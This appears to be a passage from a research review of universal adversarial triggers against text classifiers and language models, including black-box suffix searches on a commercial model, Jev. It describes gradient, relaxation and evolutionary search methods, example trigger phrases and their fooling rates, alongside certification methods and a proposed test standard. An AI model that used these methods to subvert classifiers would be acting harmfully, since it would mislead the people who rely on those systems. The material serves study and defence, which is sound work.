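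*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a measurement on larger models that has a similar limit. It fits a direction in the hidden layers of Llama and Mistral models that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Directions fitted on five random selections of the data were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 means the same direction). But each selection contained 80% of the data, so any two shared most of their prompts. The similarity also shows only that the average direction is stable, and the shortest paths from individual prompts could still point in many directions around it.

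Subhash and colleagues offer another geometric explanation, based on the location of triggers rather than on the boundary. They compared GPT-2's final-layer representations of triggers with those of several groups of sentences, and found that the triggers were closest to the kind of text they were meant to produce. But the triggers contained words on the same subject as that text, which could by itself explain why they were close. Two of the triggers were also close to sentences arguing the opposite view.

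### The layerwise trigger study

One study does carry a singular-vector method over from images to text. The image version comes from Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*. Instead of aiming at the final answer, they looked for one vector that disturbs a chosen hidden layer as much as possible, hoping that the disturbance would carry through to the answer. For a small vector $v$, the change in the layer's output is roughly $J(x)\,v$, where the matrix $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. They therefore maximised

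$$\sum_{x} \|J(x)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{with the size of } v \text{ fixed}$$

If one measures both sizes as ordinary length, the answer is the top singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking all the matrices $J(x)$ vertically. The best vectors, computed from just 64 images with the usual maximum pixel change of 10, fooled 60% of validation images on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50.

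Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, adapted this to triggers for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Their objective replaces the free vector $v$ with the difference between a new trigger and the current one, $t$:

$$\max_{W}\; \sum_{x} \big\|J(t\oplus x)\,(WV - t)\big\|_q^q$$

$V$ lists the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. $W$ has one row per trigger position, and each row gives every token a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. Each position can therefore hold a blend of tokens during the calculation.

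The method starts with equal weight on every word in the vocabulary and computes how fast the objective rises with each weight. If a four-word vocabulary has rates of 0.1, 0.7, −0.2 and 0.3, putting all the weight on the second word maximises the linear estimate of the objective. The solution is therefore a real token and needs no rounding. In practice, the researchers kept the ten best candidates for each position, ran the model with them, and chose the ones that changed the most answers.

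They compared this with the search by Wallace and colleagues, which they altered so that neither method used the correct labels. The table gives the average percentage fooling rate over five datasets and three models.

| Longest trigger allowed, in tokens | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier search | 16.3 | 30.0 | 38.4 | 41.5 | 42.7 | 43.1 |
| Layerwise search | 15.0 | 30.5 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 42.9 | 43.2 |

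The methods are equally effective, but the layerwise figures are the best of 72 combinations of layer and $q$. Trying them all took about 325 hours of GPU time, compared with 5 for the earlier search. If targeting shared directions in the hidden layers were the key to fooling these models, one would expect the layerwise method to do better given the extra computation.

The layerwise triggers seem to transfer to other models better than those from the earlier search. Three-token layerwise triggers fooled other models trained on the same task 39.8% of the time on average, compared with 30.5% for the earlier search. Most of the gain came from MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, where the average rose from 32.5% to 50.7%. On film reviews it rose only from 29.1% to 31.6%. Triggers moved to a different task, but the same model architecture, worked 23.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.4% for the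 earlier search.

But the comparison gives the new method an advantage. For each transfer, the researchers had a layerwise trigger from each of the 12 layers and used the target model to choose among them, with validation data or a similar dataset. The earlier search supplied only one trigger. Tsymboi and colleagues acknowledge that this extra tuning plays a crucial role, so the gain may come from having 12 triggers to choose from.

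Another difference from images is that the upper layers generally gave the best triggers for text, whereas Khrulkov and Oseledets got their best image vectors from layers near the input. Tsymboi and colleagues suggest that the bias lies in the upper layers because training on a specific task mostly changes those layers. They add that lower or middle layers might be better for moving triggers between tasks, but 13 of their 18 best triggers for new tasks came from the upper half of the network.

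On three of the five datasets, the fooling rates level off where they would if every input were pushed towards one label. That is about 50% on film reviews and QNLI, where the two labels are about equally common, and about 70% on MRPC, where about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases. These rates match what a single vector can do to a linear classifier. On RTE, an inference dataset that also has two balanced labels, the best triggers changed at most 18% of answers. The plateaus don't identify the cause, because a word that the model strongly associates with one label would have the same effect.

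### Words that go with labels

Wallace and colleagues tested this second explanation on SNLI, the collection of premise and hypothesis pairs. They measured how strongly each word in the hypotheses goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{label}) = \log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

The value is zero if the word is as common under that label as elsewhere. Suppose a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, and a word appears in 300 hypotheses, 270 of them contradictions. Its PMI with "contradiction" is $\log(0.9/0.333)$, or about 0.99. A word that appears only twice, both times in contradictions, would score higher, at 1.10. To prevent this, the researchers added 100 to every count, which lowers the first score to about 0.62 and the second to about 0.01.

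They then looked up ten trigger words for each label. Of the 30 words, 23 ranked in the top 5% for the label they pushed the model towards, including all ten contradiction words but only five of the ten entailment words. "Conspicuous" and "environments" ranked in the bottom third.

Words with high PMI for contradiction can also work as triggers, even when chosen without any search. When the researchers put such words in front of entailment hypotheses, "no" cut one model's accuracy to 2.26% and "naked" cut it to 3.77%. Counting how often words appear with each label can therefore produce triggers nearly as strong as those from a gradient search, at least on this dataset.

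Contradiction pairs probably resist the attack because the cue for entailment is the overlap between the two sentences, which no fixed word can raise for every pair. The predictions fit this account. Before the attack, the decomposable attention model classified 5.1% of contradiction pairs as entailment and 10.1% as neutral. Putting "joyously" in front raised the neutral share to 29.0% but lowered the entailment share to 0.03%.

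Geometrically, there seems to be a shared direction that moves inputs away from entailment, but none that works as well for moving them toward it. The longer trigger "mammals tall beings interact near" did better on contradiction pairs, but it too contains a strongly associated word, "near", which is in the top 0.1% for entailment.

Associations explain much less in reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues counted which words tend to appear within four tokens of the answer to each type of question. For each type, they made 20 random combinations of the ten highest-ranked words and kept the best. On BiDAF, these triggers produced the target answer for 25.5% of "who" questions, 29.1% of "when" questions, 19.9% of "where" questions and none of the "why" questions. Triggers found by search reached 44% to 48% on the first three and 31.6% on "why". Word order also matters in this task, and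 counts of separate words don't capture it.

Tsymboi and colleagues repeated the PMI check on their own triggers and found that many of the trigger words ranked high. On QNLI, for example, "billion" is among the words most associated with sentences that contain the answer to a question. But they print ten words per label in order of rank, so the lists may leave out trigger words with weak associations. They also didn't exclude sentiment words, and some of their film-review triggers contain "worthless" or "enjoyable".

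### Dominant labels in images and news

Both kinds of attack tend to send inputs to a few labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in a cluster led to the same label. The researchers suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so a perturbation is likely to push an image into one of them.

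In the news experiments, Sci/Tech was the dominant label every time Behjati and colleagues searched for a trigger without choosing a target label, which they attributed to its technical vocabulary. Adding one word cut accuracy to 55.7% when they targeted Sci/Tech, but only to between 79% and 85% when they targeted any of the other three labels.

If a universal perturbation mostly produced one label because that label's region was large, random changes should often produce it too. Later image work suggests otherwise. Random noise strong enough to change over 40% of labels almost never produced "brain coral", the label that a universal perturbation gave to 90% of images. The perturbation may instead contain texture that the network associates with coral, as the news classifier does "abandonware" with technology. For news, one could check which labels change when random words are added, but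 Behjati and colleagues report only the average loss of accuracy.

The two explanations are also compatible, because an association in the data can create a shared direction. A linear text classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. A word that appears mostly in Sci/Tech stories gets a large weight for Sci/Tech, so adding it to any article raises the Sci/Tech score by the same amount. It is still disputed whether text models also have shared directions that can't be traced to such associations.

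### A model that gets its task in the prompt

Testing a model trained on broad data, with its task given in the prompt, distinguishes the explanations better than testing a classifier trained on one dataset. The model can be one that has never seen the dataset's labels, so it can't have learned to link them to quirks in how people wrote that dataset. If those quirks cause the errors, triggers such as "championship" should lose most of their effect, and the triggers that still work should mainly be words that are real evidence for a label. If the errors come from a set of directions built into the network, it should be possible to find triggers without any labels, and they should work on many questions.

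Xu and colleagues came close to this test with RoBERTa. They took text from Wikipedia, hid one word in each passage, and searched for triggers that made the model worse at guessing it. They then trained copies of the model on six tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per label and a template with a blank for the model to fill in. On average, at least one of three five-token triggers changed 49.9% of the model's correct answers, compared with about 18% for three random strings of the same length. On copies of BERT trained the same way, the RoBERTa triggers changed about 41%.

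The search for these triggers never used the tasks' labels, so the triggers can't come from them. The researchers trace triggers such as "Code Copy Replay WATCHED Share" to menus and buttons left in the web pages that the model trained on. This suggests that associations are again responsible, this time from the broad training data. Triggers made for conventionally trained classifiers, which use a new output layer instead of filling in a blank, were barely more effective than random words. More training examples also weakened the attack on the prompted models. The vulnerability is therefore not a fixed property of the underlying network.

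Neither explanation fully fits the 2026 suffixes for the commercial model Jev. Shuffling their words removed the effect completely, which would be unexpected if each word acted separately. A set of directions common to all questions also wouldn't explain why most of the suffixes worked poorly on other questions, although one worked very well on five other datasets.

Singular values alone wouldn't decide the matter, because word associations can produce a shared direction as well. The following measurements would be more informative.

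| Measurement | If word-label associations are the cause | If the network has shared directions of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a classifier on data in which each trigger word is equally common under every label, then search again | Old triggers fail and new ones are much weaker | New triggers are about as strong |
| Choose words by PMI, with as many trials on the model as a gradient search gets | About as effective as the gradient search | Clearly less effective |
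| Put different questions to one model about the same texts, and compare the main directions of the shortest paths | Directions differ with the question | Directions largely coincide |

The third measurement suits current language models best because it needs neither retraining nor the original training data. But it needs the model's gradients, so outsiders could run it on open models but not on Jev.

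## What a search for one would need

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, each token added to a trigger multiplies the number of possible triggers by 30,000. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at 10,000 evaluations a second, a fast but plausible rate for a small classifier. An evaluation is one run of the model on one text.

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time with one text each | Time with 1,000 texts each |
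|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 2 | 900 million | 25 hours | 2.9 years |
| 3 | 27 trillion | 86 years | 86,000 years |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²² | 77 billion years | 77 trillion years |

The last column is more relevant because a universal trigger has to work on most texts, and testing it on one text gives little evidence of that. A search can save time by dropping weak candidates early. Suppose a search is only for triggers with a fooling rate of at least 50%, and it drops any that change fewer than three of the first 20 answers. It would lose a good trigger about once in 5,000 cases. This screening would take about three weeks for two-token triggers and 1,700 years for three-token triggers, plus the time to finish testing the survivors.

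Exhaustive search can settle whether a trigger exists, but only at the shortest trigger lengths. Other methods have to skip nearly all the candidates, and they differ in how they choose which to skip.

### Estimating each swap from the gradient

The 2019 search by Wallace and colleagues scores every possible swap with a straight-line estimate. If the new token's embedding differs from the old one by $d$, the true change in the loss is

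$$L(e+d)-L(e) = d^{\top}\nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}H\,d + \dots$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. The search keeps only the first term. The next term grows with the square of the distance, so a token twice as far away has roughly four times the error. An image search can take steps as small as it likes, but a text search has to jump from token to token. Distant tokens also tend to get the most extreme scores, because a large $d$ makes the first term large, so the estimate often favours the tokens it is least reliable for.

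Running the model on a shortlist of swaps catches those the estimate overrated, but it can't recover a good token that was ranked too low to make the shortlist. The method is still hard to outperform. When Song and colleagues reran it, an eight-word trigger cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 15.5%.

A search that changes one position at a time will also struggle to find words that only work together. Deleting a single key word from the suffixes for the commercial model Jev removed nearly all their effect. A search that built such a phrase one word at a time would show almost no progress until the last word was in place.

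### Mixing tokens by probability

A search can avoid jumps between words by letting each position hold a mixture of them. Every word in the vocabulary gets a probability, and the model receives the average of the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. The average changes smoothly, so ordinary gradient steps work. At the end, the search has to pick one word for each position.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, used this relaxation on text classifiers. The weight on word $i$, which has probability $p_i$, is

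$$C_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + \varepsilon_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + \varepsilon_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The random noise $\varepsilon_i$ makes the search try different words, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how close the mixture is to a single word. For example, suppose three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there is no noise. At $\tau = 1$ the weights equal the probabilities. At $\tau = 0.5$ the most likely word has about two thirds of the weight, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it has 99.4%. At a low temperature, replacing the mixture with a single word at the end does little harm, but the gradients become erratic, which defeats the purpose of mixing.

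The typical failure is a mixture of words that fools the model even though none of the words does so alone. Suppose the model makes errors on embeddings near (1, 0), and the nearest words are "table" at (0, 0) and "river" at (2, 0). An even mixture of the two is exactly (1, 0), but choosing either word moves the embedding a full unit away, a loss much like the one from projection.

In their own comparison, Yang and colleagues rate the relaxation's success as "medium" and a plain greedy search's as "highest". The greedy search tests individual replacements on the model. For a 326-word review, with five words to change and 500 possible replacements for each, it needs about 2,800 runs. Both methods edit every text separately, so the ratings are evidence of how well each technique works on individual texts, not of how well it would find a universal trigger. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks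 against Text Transformers* (2021) applies the relaxation to transformers and adds penalties for unnatural wording and changed meaning. To look for a trigger this way, one would use the same probabilities for every text in the batch.

### A fixed shift in an autoencoder

Song and colleagues used an autoencoder, which turns texts into numerical codes and back, to write trigger phrases. *Generating natural adversarial examples with universal perturbations for text classification* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses an autoencoder to rewrite the input itself. The method converts each text to a code, adds the same vector to every code, and decodes the results. On SNLI, this cut the accuracy of the inference model ESIM on entailment pairs from 88.35% to 2.26%.

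Adding one vector to every input and decoding the result into text is closer to the method used for images than any trigger is. No rounding is needed, but the decoder can change what the text means. Given a premise about a man playing a guitar, it might turn "A man is playing an instrument" into "A man is playing a game", which no longer follows from the premise. Gao and colleagues report that their texts read naturally, but a text that reads naturally can still have a different correct label from the original.

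Autoencoders also rarely reproduce a text exactly, so some of the fall in accuracy could come from the rebuilding alone. Decoding the same texts with no shift would measure how much. As an editing rule, the method needs no queries to the classifier, but it is not short because it includes an autoencoder. That may matter little, since only the shift is fitted to the classifier.

### Searching without training data

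In their data-free search, Singla and colleagues used about 300 artificial strings in place of 900 real reviews, and 400 in place of 9,000 SNLI pairs. One of the strings for positive reviews begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". The resulting trigger also lowered a second sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 32%.

This kind of search finds whatever the model most strongly associates with a class, including openly critical words and quirks of SNLI. It finds little when no single word is a strong cue. On contradiction pairs, its best word lowered ESIM's accuracy only from 79% to 66%. The best word found with real data lowered it to 64%, so the lack of real data wasn't the main obstacle.

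Li and colleagues needed just one text for their search. A gradient from a single text is unreliable, so they averaged it over ten altered copies of the text's embeddings. In one version they added a little random noise to the copies, and in the other they placed the copies along a straight line from zero to the original. The better of the two versions did at least as well as the ordinary search on 21 of the 33 models where the ordinary search had any success.

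### Searching from probabilities alone

The methods above use gradients, which an outsider can't get from a closed model. An outsider can still search by changing a candidate, checking whether the wrong answer has become more probable, and keeping the changes that help.

*Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) uses BERT to propose words, which keeps the phrases fairly fluent, and selects among them using the target model's loss and accuracy. Its best trigger made an LSTM misclassify 80.1% of positive film reviews, compared with 89.1% for the gradient search. Some of its triggers for longer reviews contain words that express sentiment themselves, such as "amazing" and "unfunny", so some of the changed predictions may not be errors.

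A search needs feedback from the model. Liu and colleagues compared strategies on three emails that Jev had classified correctly. Random edits that ignored Jev's probabilities never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 7%. An evolutionary search, which keeps the best candidates and recombines them, flipped the answer for one email and raised the probability of the wrong answer to 48% for each of the other two. A model that returns only its final answer would be much harder to search, because there would be no way to see which failed candidates had come closer to succeeding.

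These searches mostly fail because they run out of queries. In the same study's searches for suffixes tailored to one document, most successes came after 1,000 queries, and the success rate was still rising when the researchers stopped at 2,000.

### Why a failed search does not prove absence

The clearest example is Liu and colleagues' search on AG News. The suffix it found flipped 10% of news stories, while a suffix found on research papers flipped at least 90% of them. The search tried 5,000 candidates, and the average probability of the wrong answer on its ten training stories never passed 50%. Its rules allowed the better suffix, which was 14 tokens long when the limit was 32 and contained none of the words barred for news.

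That is unsurprising, because the search built its suffixes mainly from a list of about 110 words, and that list alone allows $110^{10}$, or $2.6\times10^{20}$, sequences of ten words.

A search tailored to one document can do worse than a fixed suffix. On encyclopedia entries, Liu and colleagues found a tailored suffix for only 1 of 20 documents, but their universal suffix flipped 63% of other entries. On full research papers, the figures were 5% and 50%. The universal search had a far larger budget, up to 5,000 candidates each tested on ten documents, which probably explains much of the difference. The low rates for tailored suffixes therefore reflect the budget at least as much as they reflect Jev.

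Different searches can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The table shows the percentage of inputs that three-word triggers switched to the target label in experiments by Li and colleagues.

| Classifier | Gradient from many texts | One text, noisy copies | One text, copies along a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional, learned embeddings | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Yelp reviews, convolutional, learned embeddings | 100 | 0 | 0 |
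| Yelp reviews, LSTM, learned embeddings | 55 | 26 | 100 |
| Yelp reviews, self-attention, FastText embeddings | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| AG News, self-attention, FastText embeddings | 10 | 38 | 13 |

A researcher who had used only the noisy copies would have called the two convolutional models immune, though a trigger existed that fooled them every time. No method was best in every case, so the low attack success rates for some self-attention models are lower bounds on their vulnerability.

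Sampling triggers at random supports a statistically sound but weak conclusion. If 30,000 random three-token triggers all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all such triggers work, but nearly 2.7 billion could still work.

How much a failure should count depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose someone thinks a trigger is as likely as not to exist, and uses a search that finds existing triggers 60% of the time. After a failure, the probability that one exists is

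$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5} \approx 29\%$$

One could estimate the 60% by planting triggers. A colleague would train several copies of the classifier to give a wrong answer whenever a secret phrase appears, and the searcher would try to recover an effective phrase from each copy. Planted phrases may be easier to find than natural weaknesses, so this test would probably overestimate how well the search works. It would still be more informative than reporting only that the search failed.

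### What could prove absence

For one-token triggers, trying every token is enough. The result holds for one model, one vocabulary, one position in the text and the texts in the sample. Extending it to new texts requires an allowance for luck, because with 30,000 candidates some will look weaker in the sample than they really are. For $N$ triggers and $n$ randomly chosen texts, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

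$$\Pr(\text{some trigger's true rate is more than } \epsilon \text{ above its sample rate}) \le N e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With $N = 30{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 665 texts bring this probability down to 5%. So if no token changes more than 20% of the answers in such a sample, one can be 95% confident that none changes more than 30% of answers in general. At 10,000 evaluations a second, the check takes about half an hour. Checking all 27 trillion three-token triggers would require a sample of only about 1,700 texts, but there are too many triggers to test them all.

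No search is necessary for very simple models. If the most negative word in a linear sentiment classifier's vocabulary has a weight of −2, three added words can lower a review's score by at most 6. Suppose five positive reviews score 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 above the threshold. Repeating the most negative word three times flips the first three, and no other three-word trigger can flip more.

Deep networks need certified bounds, which are mathematical guarantees that no permitted change can do more than a stated amount of damage. Interval bound propagation, a common method, replaces each input number with a range and calculates the resulting range at every later step. If $a$ lies between 1 and 3 and $b$ between 0 and 1, then $2a-b$ lies between 1 and 6. If the model answers "dog" whenever this total is positive, no permitted change can alter the answer. The ranges always contain the true values but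 are often far too wide. When two units both copy $a$ and a later unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −2 to 2.

Checking each input separately also makes the bounds looser, because it ignores the requirement that a universal perturbation be the same for every input. Suppose one photograph changes label only when perturbed in one direction, and another only when perturbed in the opposite direction. Separate checks certify neither, although no single perturbation can fool both. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certification method that accounts for this. It combines simplified linear bounds on the network with integer programming to enforce a shared perturbation. The paper also shows how to use a random batch to derive a bound for the whole population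 of inputs.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, train image networks so that they are easier to certify. The quantity to bound is the highest fooling rate of any permitted perturbation:

$$\gamma^* = \max_{\|u\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \Pr_x\big(\hat f(x+u)\neq \hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat f$ is the classifier's predicted label, and $\epsilon$ is now the most any pixel can change. Under the 2017 definition, no universal perturbation exists if $\gamma^*$ is below $1-\delta$.

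For each image in a batch, Xu and Singh compute the perturbations that fool the network on the other images, and train the network to withstand small regions around those. They leave out the perturbation made for the image itself, because one that works on a single image isn't universal and training against it would reduce accuracy. With this training, the certified accuracy under universal perturbations was 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for networks trained on perturbations found by an attack. The 1.51% means that the method could prove robustness for hardly any inputs. A perturbation that fools those networks almost every time may not exist.

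Xu and Singh's guarantee is for a small vector added to an image, so it doesn't cover a trigger phrase placed in front of a text. The nearest equivalent in a text model is the vector that Gao and Oates added to every embedding, which is also continuous and capped in size. To cover triggers, one could draw a box around all the vocabulary's embeddings and propagate it through the model. The guarantee would be valid but probably useless, because nearly all of the box is empty space between tokens. Grouping similar tokens would give smaller boxes. A search could then discard any group that provably can't change enough answers, and split the remaining groups further. In the worst case it would try every trigger, but it might eliminate most of them without running the model on each.

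### A test both sides could accept

The 2017 image results are a natural standard for a search in text. The weakest pattern fooled the network it was made for on 78% of held-out images, the lowest rate for a pattern tried on a different network was 39%, and random noise fooled networks on at most 13%. People who think text has an equivalent could try to match those figures under conditions that sceptics had agreed to beforehand.

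1. **Fix the change and its size.** The entry is a phrase of at most five tokens, or an editing rule that needs no queries and is much smaller than the model. If every text has at least 125 tokens, the phrase adds no more than 4% to its length, a rough counterpart to the 4% limit for images.
2. **Use tasks with many labels.** With the 14 types of encyclopedia entry in DBpedia, a phrase that pushes every input towards one label can reach a fooling rate of 93%, instead of 50% with two classes. Sceptics can then ask for errors in every class except the one the phrase favours, which is roughly what image patterns achieve.
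3. **Separate the search from the test.** The searcher hands over one finished phrase before seeing the held-out texts, and reports how many candidates the search tried. Several independent searches would show how much depends on luck.
4. **Have people relabel the texts with the phrase in place.** The fooling rate should then count only the texts whose correct answer stayed the same.
5. **Run the controls on the same texts.** These are a neutral phrase of the same length, chosen in advance, and the winning phrase with its words shuffled. For an editing rule, the control is an equal number of harmless edits.
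6. **Try new models and new questions.** At least one model should come from a different developer and have different training data. Results for new models and new tasks belong in separate columns.

If no entry meets the standard, that is evidence against the existence of a universal perturbation only to the extent that the searches have been shown to find planted triggers, or that exhaustive checks and certified bounds have ruled out the alternatives.

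The number of texts matters most for the controls, where the hoped-for result is zero. Liu and colleagues' neutral note flipped none of 264 documents. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in 264 independent documents would be $(1-p)^{264}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/264} \approx 1.1\%$$

so a true rate of up to about 1.1% remains possible at 95% confidence. With only the 30 documents from one dataset, the limit would be 9.5%. Measuring a fooling rate near 50% to within five points takes about 385 texts. Doing so separately for each of 14 classes takes about 5,400.

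These figures assume that the texts are independent. Liu and colleagues also report no flips in 10,240 tests in which the added text used common tricks, such as openly asking Jev for the wrong answer. If those tests were independent, that result would put the true rate below 0.03%. But many of them reused the same emails with different additions or different versions of the question, and repeated tests on one email are weak evidence of how Jev would treat another.
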